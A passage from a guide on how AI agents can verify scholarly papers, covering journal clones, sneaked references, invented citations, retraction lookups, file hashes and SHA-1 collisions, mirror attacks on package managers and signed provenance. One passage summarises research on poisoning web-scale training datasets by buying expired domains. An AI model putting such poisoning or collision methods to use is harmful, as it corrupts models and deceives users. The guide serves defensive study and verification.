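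The DOI prefix and the domain name revealed the fraud. Elsevier's DOIs normally start with 10.1016, and the clones' address, sciencedirects.com, had an extra "s". The company whose prefix the clones used said that it published no journals and did not manage the content behind its identifiers. In December, more than two months after sciencedirects.com was registered, Retraction Watch (2024) reported that Crossref had suspended the company's membership.

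To catch such a clone, an agent can look up the journal's publisher by ISSN and compare it with the owners of the DOI prefix and the website. An unexpected prefix alone doesn't prove fraud, because journals change publishers and their older articles keep their original DOIs. Fraud is much more likely if the domain is only a few months old or the papers have nothing to do with the journal's title. Some hijackers print unregistered, fake DOIs starting with 12, 16 or 20, which an agent can reject at once.

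Retraction Watch's Hijacked Journal Checker lists the web addresses of known clones. Abalkina told Retraction Watch that the list grows by 70 to 80 journals a year. A clone of the *Journal of Informetrics* was still operating after she alerted the publisher. An agent should reject any site on the list, but an unlisted site could still be a clone.

### False records in genuine registries

Registries mostly store what their members send them. Crossref states that it doesn't "curate or clean up the metadata in any way".

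Some publishers have registered references with Crossref that their articles do not contain. *Sneaked references* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2023) describes an article that had 107 citations but only 62 downloads after less than two months online. Most of the citations came from articles in three journals of another publisher, but those articles did not mention the paper. One article in those journals listed 7 references, while its Crossref record had 47. Across the three journals, at least 5,978 of 65,836 registered references (9%) were false, and they mainly benefited two authors.

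A second case was much larger. *Detection of metadata manipulations* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2025) compared one journal's registered references with those in its PDFs and found 80,205 sneaked references in 2,782 records, all citing the same journal. One article had gained 6,059 citations. A different comparison method gave nearly the same total. The researchers could not establish whether anyone had done this deliberately. False references in the *International Journal of Laser Dentistry* probably came from an honest mistake, because the journal had reused one long reference list for every article.

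Sneaked references don't affect the title, authors or web address that an agent needs to find the official copy, but they make citation counts poor evidence that a paper is genuine. An agent checking what an article cites should read the reference list in the article itself.

The journal and date registered for a work can also be false. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found 1,655 papers on Zenodo attributed to two journals that do not exist. Many of the papers have invented authors. When the researchers asked a Claude model from May 2025 for a fictional expert, it named an Elena Vasquez in 66% of its answers. That is also the most common author name in the Zenodo set, appearing on 77 papers.

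All 1,655 papers have real DOIs, so an agent that only checked whether a DOI works would accept every one. Other parts of the records expose them:

- Crossref has no record of either journal.
- The publication dates, which the uploader types in, run from 2020 to 2023, but DataCite's server registered 99% of the DOIs in March and April 2026.
- None of the records links to a publisher's DOI, as authors' own deposits of published articles normally do.

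A more careful forger could add a link to some publisher's DOI, but could not change the registration date. A late date is suspicious only alongside other signs, because authors often deposit old papers years after publication.

Authors' names are a less reliable test. Real people are named Elena Vasquez, and newer Claude models used the name much less often. The models favoured none of the other most frequent author names in the Zenodo set. Maiberg (2026) reports in *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* that Brzozowski expects the link between particular names and particular models to weaken as generated text enters the training data of other models.

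In May 2026 the academic search engine Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the 1,655 papers, but any index that harvests DataCite's records could add them. An agent that searched for one of their titles would then find an entry with a working DOI.

### Searching by title

Agents often find a paper in another paper's reference list and then search for its title. Some of these papers do not exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. They searched for each title in two large indexes and then in Google Scholar. Even before ChatGPT, a small share of references failed to match because of misprints and obscure sources, so the researchers used that rate as a baseline and counted only the excess.

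Papers from 2025 contain an estimated 146,932 references to non-existent works, assuming that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year. In August, such references made up 0.27% of all references in PubMed Central and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers mainly the social sciences and law. Most of the increase came from papers with only a few of these references, so an agent cannot avoid the problem by skipping the few papers that have many. In a sample of bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% of the invented references were still in the articles when journals published them.

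These references make a title search less reliable. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries that they could not link to any real publication. An entry that an agent finds may come from another paper with the same mistake. The agent should count a work as found only if the search leads to the text itself or to a registered record that passes the comparison. The audit used a looser rule, accepting a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so it probably missed some invented works.

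A famous author's name does not show that a reference is real. When invented references named real researchers, those people tended to have published more and been cited more than researchers named in comparable real references.

References with an identifier may be less likely to be invented. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises an audit in *The Lancet* of 97.1 million biomedical references with a DOI or PubMed ID. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references, about 0.004%, which is far below Zhao and colleagues' figure for PubMed Central. The two audits used different methods and covered different periods, but part of the gap probably exists because most invented references have no identifier to check.

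References that include an identifier can still be deceptive. İlter's second audit found nine "chimeric" references, which combine parts of real papers into a paper that does not exist. One had the correct arXiv number for Self-Refine, a 2023 paper on language models, but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. An agent that looked up only the number would have found a real paper and taken the reference as confirmed.

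Comparing the authors would have exposed this reference, but the method is unreliable. İlter's automatic comparison flagged only two of the nine. Five had titles so altered that the search no longer found the real paper, and the software classed the other two as harmless title variations. İlter had to read the entries to identify them, and no second person checked the verdicts.

### Genuine works without a record

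Theses, government reports and older works often have no identifier, and the main indexes may not list them. A missing record is therefore weak evidence of a counterfeit. In İlter's second audit, the software flagged 49 references as possibly fabricated, either because it found no match or because the identifier belonged to a different work. Only five were fabricated, and most of the rest were real.

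Specialised reference checkers make the same mistake. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. They had verified 71 of the references by hand and found problems in the other 33, such as a wrong DOI, the wrong authors or no trace of the work.

| Tool | Problem references detected (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
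| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker detected almost every problem but also flagged half of the sound references. The sample is small, and some errors came from misreading the PDFs rather than from gaps in the databases. Still, an agent should use such a tool only to decide which references to examine more closely.

For a work without an identifier, the agent should go to the organization that issued it. A thesis should be in the university's repository, and a government report should be on the agency's site. For an old book, a library catalogue can at least confirm that the book exists. If the agent can't find the work in any of these places, it should treat the copy as unconfirmed rather than counterfeit.

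A missing record is stronger evidence of a problem when a record would normally exist. If a journal registers all its articles with Crossref, a recent article attributed to that journal should have a record there. If the lookup worked and found no record, the agent has good reason not to rely on the copy.

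## Checking for retractions, corrections and later versions

After a journal corrects or retracts an article, mirrors and personal pages often keep the old file. That file still matches the original publication and has the same hash. An agent that has identified a work should therefore look up its current status, even if nothing seems wrong with the copy.

### Kinds of notice

Publishers announce most changes to an article in a separate notice. They issue a correction, also called an erratum or corrigendum, to fix a specific error and leave the rest of the article unchanged. They use an expression of concern to warn of a possible problem, often while they are still investigating it. They retract an article when readers should no longer rely on it, whether because of an honest mistake or misconduct. A retracted article normally stays online, labelled as retracted, but in rare cases, such as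 when a court orders it, the publisher removes the text and leaves only a record that the article existed.

According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidelines most large publishers follow, recommends issuing an expression of concern when a concern is credible but will take several months to resolve. The editors may then find no fault, publish a correction or retraction, or leave the expression of concern in place permanently because they could not settle the matter.

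Retraction doesn't always mean the findings are wrong. *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research* (Frampton, Woods and Scott, 2021) examined 46 retracted Covid-19 articles. Four were retracted because journals had accidentally published them twice. Another reported a Covid-19 death in pregnancy, and its authors withdrew it after learning that the death was not the first such case, although they could have fixed the error by deleting one line of the abstract.

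NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024) recommends how publishers should label affected articles. For a retraction, they should put "RETRACTED:" at the start of the title, including the colon so that software can distinguish a retracted article from one about retracted teeth, for example. They should also watermark the PDF, print the retraction date on its first page, link the article and the notice to each other, and make the notice free to read. For an expression of concern, NISO recommends the links but notes that publishers don't generally change the title or add a watermark, so an agent that has only the PDF may see no warning. The recommendations are voluntary and do not cover ordinary corrections.

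### Old copies without a warning

Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, looked for copies of 1,779 retracted articles outside the publishers' own sites and summarised the results in The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Secret Life of Retracted Articles* (2012). He found 321 public copies, and only about 5% carried a retraction notice. Almost all the copies were the publisher's version, so they would have looked official. Most were on respectable sites, with 43% in PubMed Central and 29% on the pages of university departments, laboratories and individual researchers. Another 7% were on commercial sites, which used them to promote products such as dietary supplements.

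PubMed displayed retraction notices in its own entries at the time, but a reader who followed a Google result straight to the full text in PubMed Central saw no notice. An agent that downloads a PDF directly from its search results can miss a warning in the same way.

More recent studies also found many copies of retracted articles that weren't marked as retracted. *An analysis of availability and implications of unlabeled retracted articles on Sci-Hub* (2025) checked 16,925 articles, retracted between 2003 and 2022, against Sci-Hub, a large site that distributes papers without publishers' permission. Of those available there, 85% had no sign of the retraction. Frampton and colleagues could still find unmarked originals of 27 of the 46 Covid-19 articles they studied, although for 12 of these they found only the abstract. One retracted article, which linked Covid-19 to 5G phone networks, was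 available in full on at least 60 websites. Because the three studies counted different things, they don't show whether the problem has grown since 2012.

Official sites can also host unmarked originals. The preprint servers that first posted the Covid-19 papers were among the main sources of them.

### Why an agent can't rely on memory

A model usually can't identify a retracted article from memory, even if its training data mentioned the retraction. In April 2026 Mike Thelwall tested three models without web access for *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* He gave them the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The test favoured the models, because the articles had attracted a lot of attention online and had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Even so, OpenAI's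 GPT OSS 120B answered "no" for 82% of them, Google's Gemma 3 27B for 84% and DeepSeek R1 70B for 88%. All three were wrong about the same 125 articles.

The models often responded that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction. They had apparently searched the text they were given instead of recalling information about the article. When they did identify a retraction, the details they gave were usually wrong.

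Thelwall also tested the models on 34,070 articles from eight journals, nearly all of which were sound. The models made 55 false claims of retraction when given the full text and 28 when given only the title and abstract, though about half of the full-text runs produced no usable answer. Some of the false claims included an invented retraction notice that named a journal and described the supposed plagiarism.

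Such false alarms are rare, but so are retractions. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, counted 46,087 retractions among about 42.6 million publications, or roughly one in 900. Suppose 100 of 100,000 papers are retracted, and a model performs as these three did on average with titles and abstracts. It would detect about 15 of the retracted papers, miss the other 85, and wrongly flag about 57 papers that had not been retracted. An answer of "retracted" or "not retracted" from such a model would therefore not settle a paper's status.

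Training data may be part of the reason. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, for 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022. The collection contained an estimated 12,229 of them, about one in three. For 79% of a sample of 145, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. These figures are approximate because the study matched papers by title and year and used an AI model to do the checking. The study did not establish that any model's mistakes came from this collection.

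Models do much better when they are given a work's status. Three retracted articles had been included by mistake in Thelwall's set of sound ones, with "RETRACTED:" in their titles. Given the full text, the models recognised them in eight of nine runs. Gracia ran a similar test on official corrections to EU laws, in which five models saw the original and corrected wording of 59 passages and had to choose which one applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected wording 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each version had its date and a label showing which was the correction, the four larger models chose correctly in 99% to 100% of cases. The label made the test easy by practically giving the answer, but a lookup provides the same information, so an agent should look up a work's status and keep the result beside the text when it writes.

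### Looking up the status

1. Ask Crossref for any notice that updates the article's DOI.
2. Search the Retraction Watch database for the DOI. If that finds nothing, try the PubMed ID and the title.
3. Open the official page and look for notices or a newer version.
4. Read each notice to see which results it affects.
5. Repeat the lookup just before finishing the report.

Crossref acquired the Retraction Watch database in 2023. According to Crossref's *Retraction Watch*, an agent can download the database as a single file that is updated every working day, or query its retractions through the same free service that gives a DOI's title and authors. Each entry records whether it came from the publisher or from Retraction Watch.

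An agent can easily look for a retraction link in the wrong record. In an example that Crossref published, the "update-to" field is in the retraction notice's record and gives the DOI of the retracted article. An agent that looked for this field in the article's record would not find it and might conclude that the article was sound. The same example has a second entry for the retraction, from Retraction Watch, which gives the notice's own DOI where the article's should be, so an agent has to read all the entries.

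For a preprint, the agent needs to compare the copy's version number with the latest one. arXiv numbers the versions of a paper v1, v2 and so on, and usually prints the number in the margin of the PDF's first page. The paper's arXiv page lists every version with its date. If the authors withdraw a paper, arXiv adds a new version containing a notice instead of the text. The earlier versions remain available, so a mirror may have an exact copy of v2 even though the authors withdrew the paper in v3.

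Laws and technical standards have their own lists of corrections. The EU publishes corrections separately and leaves the original text online, so an agent can read the official copy and still get the wrong rule. Gracia gives the example of a directive whose French version required employers to keep certain records for at least one year, until a correction changed this to two. The agent needs the consolidated version, which includes such corrections. For internet standards, it should check the list of errata that the standards' editor maintains.

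What the agent can still use depends on the notice. Suppose the journal corrects the invented trial report because a table gave 12 cases of liver damage instead of 21. The hazard ratio of 0.97 still stands, but the agent can't use the old table to say how safe the drug is. If the journal had instead retracted the article because the investigators could not produce their data, the agent should not use any of its results as evidence, though it could still mention the trial and say that the article was retracted.

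The second lookup takes only a moment. It will seldom find a new notice if the research took ten minutes, but it covers sources that the agent added late or read from a stored collection. The agent should query the registry directly, because Chen and colleagues' tests showed that a search service may return an old copy of the article's page.

Routine retraction checks are practical on a large scale. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, uses Retraction Watch data supplied through Crossref to flag retracted trials in its database, according to Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers*. It has since extended the check to its own reviews and found that they included scores of retracted papers.

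### Where the lookup fails

An article may be unsound even if a lookup finds no notice, because notices often come late. Oppenlaender found that the median time from publication to retraction was 41 days at IEEE, 558 days at Elsevier and 4.3 years at PLoS. Before retraction, a lookup would usually have found nothing unless the publisher had issued an expression of concern. COPE asks for notices "as soon as possible" but sets no deadline. Andrew Grey, who investigates unreliable papers, told Retraction Watch that a notice can take many months even after the journal has decided to retract.

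Some notices never reach a registry. In 2023 publishers had registered about 14,000 retractions with Crossref, while Retraction Watch had collected about 43,000, according to Information Today's *Crossref acquired Retraction Watch data to open it for the scientific community*. Together they covered around 50,000, so each list contained retractions that the other lacked. *Assessing database accuracy for article retractions* (Sebo and Sebo, 2025) compared three databases on 20 medical journals. It found 35 retracted articles, of which Retraction Watch listed 32, Web of Science 26 and PubMed 25. The total excludes any retraction that all three missed. If both a journal and its publisher have closed, there may be nobody left to issue a notice.

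An agent that searches only by DOI can also miss a notice. The DOI fields in the Retraction Watch data are sometimes blank or marked "unavailable", and some publishers have used one DOI for both the article and its notice. The agent then has to search by title. It should not require the other details to match, because Sebo and Sebo found errors in the Retraction Watch entries for 16 of the 35 articles, mostly in the publication year, article type or authors' names. They found no errors in the titles.

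A retraction notice may not explain why the publisher retracted the article. Retraction Watch classes 9,526 of IEEE's 10,094 retraction notices as giving limited or no information. When the agent can't tell the reason, it is safest to treat all of the article's results as unreliable. The agent should also check for later notices, because publishers sometimes reverse a retraction. Oppenlaender's data include 98 reinstatements, 86 of them at Elsevier.

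Corrections are harder to find than retractions. Crossref warns that the Retraction Watch data cover corrections less completely, and a publisher may issue a correction without changing the article's PDF. Some older notices are partial retractions, which COPE now advises against because readers can't easily tell which parts of the article they can still rely on. An agent has the same difficulty when a correction replaces a table but doesn't mention the abstract or the conclusions based on that table. The agent should check whether its own claim depends on the table, and leave the claim out if it can't tell whether the correction affects it.

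## Comparing a file with a registered hash

A hash is most useful when an agent can't download the official copy of an article. A publisher could publish the hash of a paywalled article without revealing any of its text, and an agent could then confirm that a mirror's file was identical to the publisher's. Software distributors have published hashes of their files for years. Scholarly publishers mostly haven't, and many genuine PDFs would fail the comparison if they did.

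### Making the comparison

1. Download the file and keep its original bytes, because merely opening and re-saving a PDF can change them.
2. Check that the whole file arrived and that it really is a PDF. A publisher's site may return a login page instead, and the hash of that page will never match.
3. Compute the SHA-256 hash of the bytes.
4. Get the expected hash from a trusted source other than the site that supplied the file.
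5. Compare all 64 characters.

Comparing only the first eight characters of the hash is unsafe. An attacker would need about four billion attempts (2³²) to find an altered file that matches them, which an ordinary computer can make in under an hour.

A full match shows that the two files are identical. If the journal's publisher registered the hash, the agent can read the mirror's file as if it had come from the publisher, whoever runs the mirror.

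Many download sites show a hash next to the link, but anyone who altered a file there could replace the hash to match, so it can reveal an incomplete download but not tampering. A hash in a forum post or a search snippet is no better unless the agent can trace it to the publisher or a registry.

### Two PDFs with the same hash

The comparison also depends on the hash function. In *Announcing the first SHA1 collision*, Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017) reported that they had broken SHA-1, an older function still in wide use, by making two PDFs that look different but have the same hash. Cryptographers call such a pair a collision.

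Producing the SHA-1 collision took about nine quintillion (2⁶³) SHA-1 computations, according to SHAttered's *We have broken SHA-1 in practice*, the team's website for the attack. That equals 6,500 years on a single processor plus 110 years on a single graphics card, but is still 100,000 times faster than brute force. The site gives the example of two rental agreements with different rents but the same SHA-1 hash. If the signature relies on SHA-1, a tenant who signs the agreement with the lower rent also produces a valid signature for the one with the higher rent. The team's paper, *The First Collision for Full SHA-1*, explains that they chose the opening bytes so that an attacker could give the two PDFs any visible content.

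MD5, an even older function, is far weaker. One smartphone can produce an MD5 collision in 30 seconds, according to SHAttered's infographic *The first concrete collision attack against SHA-1*.

These attacks only work if the attacker makes both files. To alter somebody else's article without changing its hash, an attacker would need to make a new file that matches the original's hash, and nobody has a practical way of doing that, even for MD5. An MD5 hash can therefore still reveal that a mirror has changed someone else's paper. It does not protect against a dishonest author who prepares two versions of a trial report with the same hash, deposits the one that gives 0.97, and circulates the one that gives 0.67 after the repository has registered the hash.

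SHA-256 has no known collisions, so an agent should prefer it wherever a registry offers a choice of hashes. If only a SHA-1 hash is available, the agent can run the SHAttered team's detection software, which detects a file from a collision attack without requiring the other file in the colliding pair.

### Which scholarly files have registered hashes

Zenodo stores two MD5 hashes for each file, one to detect changes made outside its own software and the other to detect and repair disk errors. Programs that download a file from Zenodo can also read a hash for it, though a client library documented on Docs.rs treats the hash as optional. An agent that finds a Zenodo dataset on a mirror can often check the copy by comparing its MD5 hash with the one from Zenodo. A match isn't evidence that the work is genuine, because Zenodo also stores hashes for the 1,655 papers it hosts from journals that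 don't exist.

Other collections offer less help with checking a single PDF. arXiv provides MD5 hashes for its bulk downloads, but each hash covers an archive of many papers. PubMed Central has listed similar values for articles in its cloud collection, but for the XML and plain-text versions rather than the publishers' PDFs. Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, derives each file's identifier from its content. If a paper cites such an identifier, an agent can recompute it from any copy of the code and compare them. These identifiers use SHA-1, so they share the weakness just described.

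Archives mainly use hashes to monitor their own storage. The Digital Preservation Coalition recommends that an organisation with several copies of a file regularly recompute their hashes, compare them with a reference value known to be correct, and replace any damaged copy with a duplicate of a good one. EIDC, a British environmental data centre, creates a report of MD5 and SHA-256 hashes when it receives data. Outsiders can use such hashes only if the archive publishes them.

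*Polar Data Journal*, which publishes descriptions of data from the Arctic and Antarctic, makes the hashes of those data public. *Possibility and prevention of inappropriate data manipulation in Polar Data Journal* (Terui, Minamiyama and Yamaji, 2019) describes the procedure. Researchers first deposit their data in an outside repository. The journal's staff then copy the data and compute their SHA-256 hash at submission, after revision and at acceptance, so that nobody can replace the data unnoticed during review. The journal publishes the referees' reports with the article, and these include the hash and a permanent download link. A reader can therefore check years later whether the repository still holds the data that the referees saw. The procedure can't detect data that were false from the start, because there is no earlier hash to compare.

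The Crossref record, where an agent already looks up a journal article's title and authors, doesn't include a hash of the article's file. "We only collect metadata", according to Crossref's *Accessing full texts*, and its example of a full-text link gives the address, file type, version and intended use, but no hash. A member that registers datasets has asked Crossref to add a field for a hash, so that any user could check whether the data had changed since publication. Major publishers don't seem to offer public lists of hashes for their PDFs either.

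Crossref has considered storing hashes for another purpose. Its 2023 proposal, *A request for comment automatic digital preservation and self healing DOIs*, described a prototype that would archive articles and redirect readers to the archived copy if the original disappeared. When a participating publisher registered an open-access PDF, the service would store its hash and later revisit the address to see whether the file had changed. The service would keep the hashes in its own database, and the proposal did not mention a public lookup. It also left out paywalled articles, for which agents most need a hash. In *Feedback on automatic digital preservation and self-healing DOIs*, Crossref's Martin Eve (2023) replies to comments on the plan and quotes a respondent who wanted established preservation services to be involved because of a "low level of trust" in the Internet Archive, where the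 plan proposed to store the copies first.

### Why genuine copies fail

Even if publishers registered a hash for every article, a genuine PDF could fail the comparison for several reasons:

- The publisher's site may stamp each page with the download date or the name of the subscribing library.
- A repository or aggregator may add a cover page with the citation and terms of use.
- Some publishers put a different identifier in the hidden data of each download, so two people who download the same article a minute apart get different hashes.
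- A site may generate the PDF again from its source. arXiv builds most of its PDFs from authors' LaTeX files, and a rebuilt PDF can differ in its internal timestamps even if every word is the same.
- The publisher may have replaced the file, for example to add a retraction watermark.

Comparing hashes can badly mislead an agent when the official file has changed since its hash was registered. Suppose a journal registers the hash of an article in 2024 and retracts the article in 2026. The official PDF now has a retraction watermark, so it no longer matches the hash, while an old copy on a mirror still matches but has no warning. An agent that relied only on the hash would choose the mirror's copy.

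*Polar Data Journal* had published only six articles by March 2019, but its hash checks had already found two mismatches. In one case, the data's hash changed with every download because the repository compressed the files afresh each time, which put a new timestamp in the archive. In the other, an author had responded to a referee's comment by asking the repository to replace the data, without telling the journal. Terui and colleagues concluded that the author had not known the rules and had no bad intent, but the referees had not seen the new data.

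Many image datasets used to train AI models are only lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the images themselves. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that some of the listed domain names had expired, so anyone could buy them and serve different images from the same addresses. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images. In a simulated attack, the researchers replaced only 1,000 images, or 0.00025%, and the resulting model misclassified a chosen picture in the way they intended 60% of the time.

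"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" recommends adding each image's SHA-256 hash to a dataset's list of image URLs and discarding any download that doesn't match. The researchers measured how many images this would discard from Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images for which they had the original files from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million had the original hash. The check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online.

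Harmless changes such as resizing or re-encoding an image cause a mismatch, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had attacked the dataset by buying domains. In the closest case, a speculator had bought a domain and returned an advertisement in place of every image. A mismatch on the open web is therefore very weak evidence of tampering. The mismatch rate for article PDFs could be higher or lower, but it would be 100% for a publisher that stamps every download.

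In the invented trial, suppose the journal had registered the hash of the PDF as it left the typesetter. The mirror's file, with its 0.67, doesn't match. The agent's user then supplies a copy that a colleague downloaded from the journal's own site. That doesn't match either, because the site added the university's name to the foot of each page. The colleague's file is much closer to the original than the mirror's, but its hash is no closer, so the agent can't use the hashes to decide which file to trust.

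Removing the stamp rarely helps because it usually doesn't restore the original bytes. The one exception is when the stamping program added its changes at the end of the file and left the earlier part alone, as the PDF format allows. An agent could then cut off the addition and hash the rest. Otherwise, it should record the copy as unconfirmed and compare the text itself, or use a fingerprint that tolerates small changes.

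### How software distributors use mirrors they don't trust

Linux distributions, such as Ubuntu and Debian, are operating systems assembled from thousands of software packages. A package manager downloads and installs these packages, usually from a mirror, which is a copy of the distributor's collection that a university or company volunteers to host. The distributor can't supervise all the mirrors, so it needs a way to protect users that doesn't depend on the mirror operators being honest.

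The best arrangement in use in 2008 was a chain of hashes. The distributor published index files that listed every package with its hash, and a short master list with the hashes of the index files. It signed only the master list. The package manager checked that signature with a key that came with the operating system, used the master list to check the index, and used the index to check the package. If a mirror's operator changed one byte of a package, the package's hash would no longer match the index. If the operator also changed the index, it would no longer match the master list, and the operator had no key to sign a new master list.

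The chain of checks could not detect an outdated master list, because an old list still has a valid signature. *Attacks on Package Managers* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues) gives the example of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. After the distributor fixes a security hole in OpenSSL, a malicious mirror can keep serving the list from before the fix. The old package matches the old list, so the user keeps the insecure version and sees no error.

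Cappos, Samuel and colleagues (2008), in *A Look In the Mirror*, tested how easily an attacker could gain control of an official software mirror. They invented a company called Lockdown Hosting, with its own website and a fictitious administrator, rented a server for $200 a month, and applied to run official mirrors for Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora, CentOS and openSUSE. All five accepted. Military and government computers then downloaded software from the mirrors.

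The researchers logged 13 days of requests to their CentOS mirror and estimated, without attacking anyone, how many of the requesting computers an attacker could have taken over under different security arrangements.

| What the distributor signed | What a malicious mirror could supply | Computers compromised in 13 days (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only the packages | Malicious software, or an old vulnerable package alongside any other | Roughly 3,500 |
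| A separate description of each package | Any mixture of old versions | About 900 |
| One master list, with no check on its age | Old versions that were all current on the same date | Under 500 |
| One master list, with checks on its age | Only current packages | 0 |

The ranking of the arrangements is more reliable than the estimates themselves. The researchers picked 25 outdated package versions at random, assumed that an attacker could exploit them, and didn't account for extra precautions that some distributions took. The middle two figures are upper limits, because some of the attacks work only on new installations and the logs didn't distinguish those from updates.

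For the checks in the last row, the master list carries an expiry date, and the package manager refuses a list that has expired or is older than the last one it received. The distributor has to sign a new list often, but the list is a small file. When the researchers combined this kind of signed master list with signed package descriptions in their package manager, Stork, the overhead was 2% to 5%. Early the next year, Samuel and Cappos (2009) reported in *package managers still vulnerable* that most major package managers had begun to fix these problems, but that some of the most popular still didn't fully protect their users.

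This work led to The Update Framework, a public specification for secure software updates. It divides the signing among four roles with separate keys:

- The root role lists the valid keys for the other three. The distributor should keep its secret keys offline.
- The targets role signs the hashes and sizes of the files that users may install.
- The snapshot role signs a list of the current version of every targets list, so that a mirror can't combine lists from different dates.
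- The timestamp role signs a short statement at frequent intervals, which gives the hash of the latest snapshot.

The timestamp key has to be kept on a computer connected to the internet, so it is the key an attacker is most likely to steal. A thief could use it to hide new releases for a time but could not get a false file accepted. A distributor can also require several keys for one role, so stealing one isn't enough. Under these rules, a hostile mirror can at worst refuse to supply updates, and the user's software will detect this.

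Debian and Ubuntu ran their own trusted server for security updates, but Cappos and colleagues found that if it was down, the package manager skipped it and accepted whatever the mirrors had. An agent would make the same mistake if it accepted a mirror's PDF without checking its hash because the registry didn't respond.

### What a registry for papers would need

A list of hashes for papers would be small. Crossref says its members register around 37,000 records a day, and a SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so a day's hashes would take up about 1.2 megabytes. Getting publishers to supply files with stable hashes would be much harder than storing the list.

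For each version of an article, the publisher would have to choose one fixed file and hash it before adding any stamp or cover page. Stamped PDFs would still not match the hash, so the publisher would also need to let some readers and archives download the fixed file. The XML version might be a better choice than the PDF because publishers already produce it for text mining, Crossref records can already link to it, and it has no page footers to stamp.

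The registry would have to keep the hashes of old versions. A package manager only needs to identify current files, but an agent that finds a five-year-old PDF needs to identify which version it is. Ideally, the registry would return "this is the version of record from 2021, which the journal corrected in 2023". Each entry therefore needs a version and a status as well as a hash. The status needs an expiry date, or a mirror could pass off an old signed entry from before the correction as current, much as a malicious software mirror can with an old signed release of OpenSSL.

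Agents would also have to check files against the registry. PubFig and FaceScrub, two of the older face datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined, listed hashes, but only one of the six most popular download programs for each dataset could verify them. The hash has to be computed from the file itself. The publishers of LAION-5B, a list of five billion images, released hashes of the web addresses and captions, but agents can't use these to tell whether an image has changed.

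Finally, a registry is an attractive target for attackers. Someone who broke into it could replace the trial report's hash with the hash of the 0.67 version, and every agent that checked the altered file would get a match. A dishonest operator could also show the false hash to some users and the true one to everyone else. To address such problems with training datasets, Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log modelled on Certificate Transparency, the system that records the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Such a log would suit papers equally well.

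Such a log only grows. The operator hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the root. Changing any entry changes the root. The operator signs and publishes a new root at regular intervals. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies one neighbouring hash for each round of pairing, and the agent uses them to recompute the published root. For a log of 100 million entries, this takes 27 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unaltered.

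An intruder could still add a new entry for the trial report, but couldn't do so secretly. The publisher could watch the log for its own DOIs and report any entry it hadn't made. If the operator showed different logs to different users, the logs' roots would differ, and users who compared them would have signed proof of the discrepancy. This protection works only if people watch the log and compare roots, and they may not notice a problem immediately, so an agent should be wary of an entry that changed within the past few days.

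A log makes false entries visible but doesn't prevent them. The company behind the cloned Elsevier and Springer journals was a Crossref member with real DOIs, so it could have registered hashes for its counterfeit papers. Elsevier might not have noticed, because the entries would have been under the other company's DOI prefix. An agent whose copy matched one of those hashes would still have needed to check who owned the prefix.

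## Checking digital signatures and Content Credentials

If a publisher signs its files, an agent that knows the publisher's public key can check a copy without a registry of hashes. The signature is included with the file, so the check works on a copy from any mirror, even if the article is paywalled. The file may have an ordinary PDF signature, which governments and companies have put on official documents for years, or Content Credentials, a newer system that began with photographs and video and now also covers text.

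The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft, writes the standard for Content Credentials. Scholarly publishers have hardly begun to use it, so most papers have no credential for an agent to check.

### What a manifest contains

A manifest is one signed record about a file. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the technical specification, divides it into three parts:

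- Assertions are separate statements about the file, such as when someone created it, which software edited it, or what its hash is.
- The claim lists the assertions and gives a hash of each one.
- The claim signature is a digital signature on the claim. It comes with a certificate, in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to a named signer.

Suppose the journal had signed the PDF of the invented trial report. If someone changed 0.97 to 0.67, the file's hash would no longer match the one stored in an assertion in the manifest. If they edited that assertion too, it would no longer match the claim. If they then edited the claim, the signature would fail, and they would need the journal's secret key to make a new one.

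C2PA calls the file's hash a hard binding because it ties the manifest to exactly one file. The manifest usually sits inside the file and can't contain its own hash, so the hash has to leave out some bytes, which the manifest lists.

If a file has become separated from its manifest, software can use a soft binding to search for the manifest in a repository. A soft binding is either an invisible watermark in the content or a fingerprint, which is a value computed from how the content looks or sounds instead of from its exact bytes.

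Soft bindings still match after small changes, so they can't detect them. A fingerprint of the trial report's pages would probably match the mirror's copy, because one different digit hardly alters a page. That match would give the agent the publisher's manifest, and the manifest's hard binding would show that the mirror's file was not the one the publisher signed.

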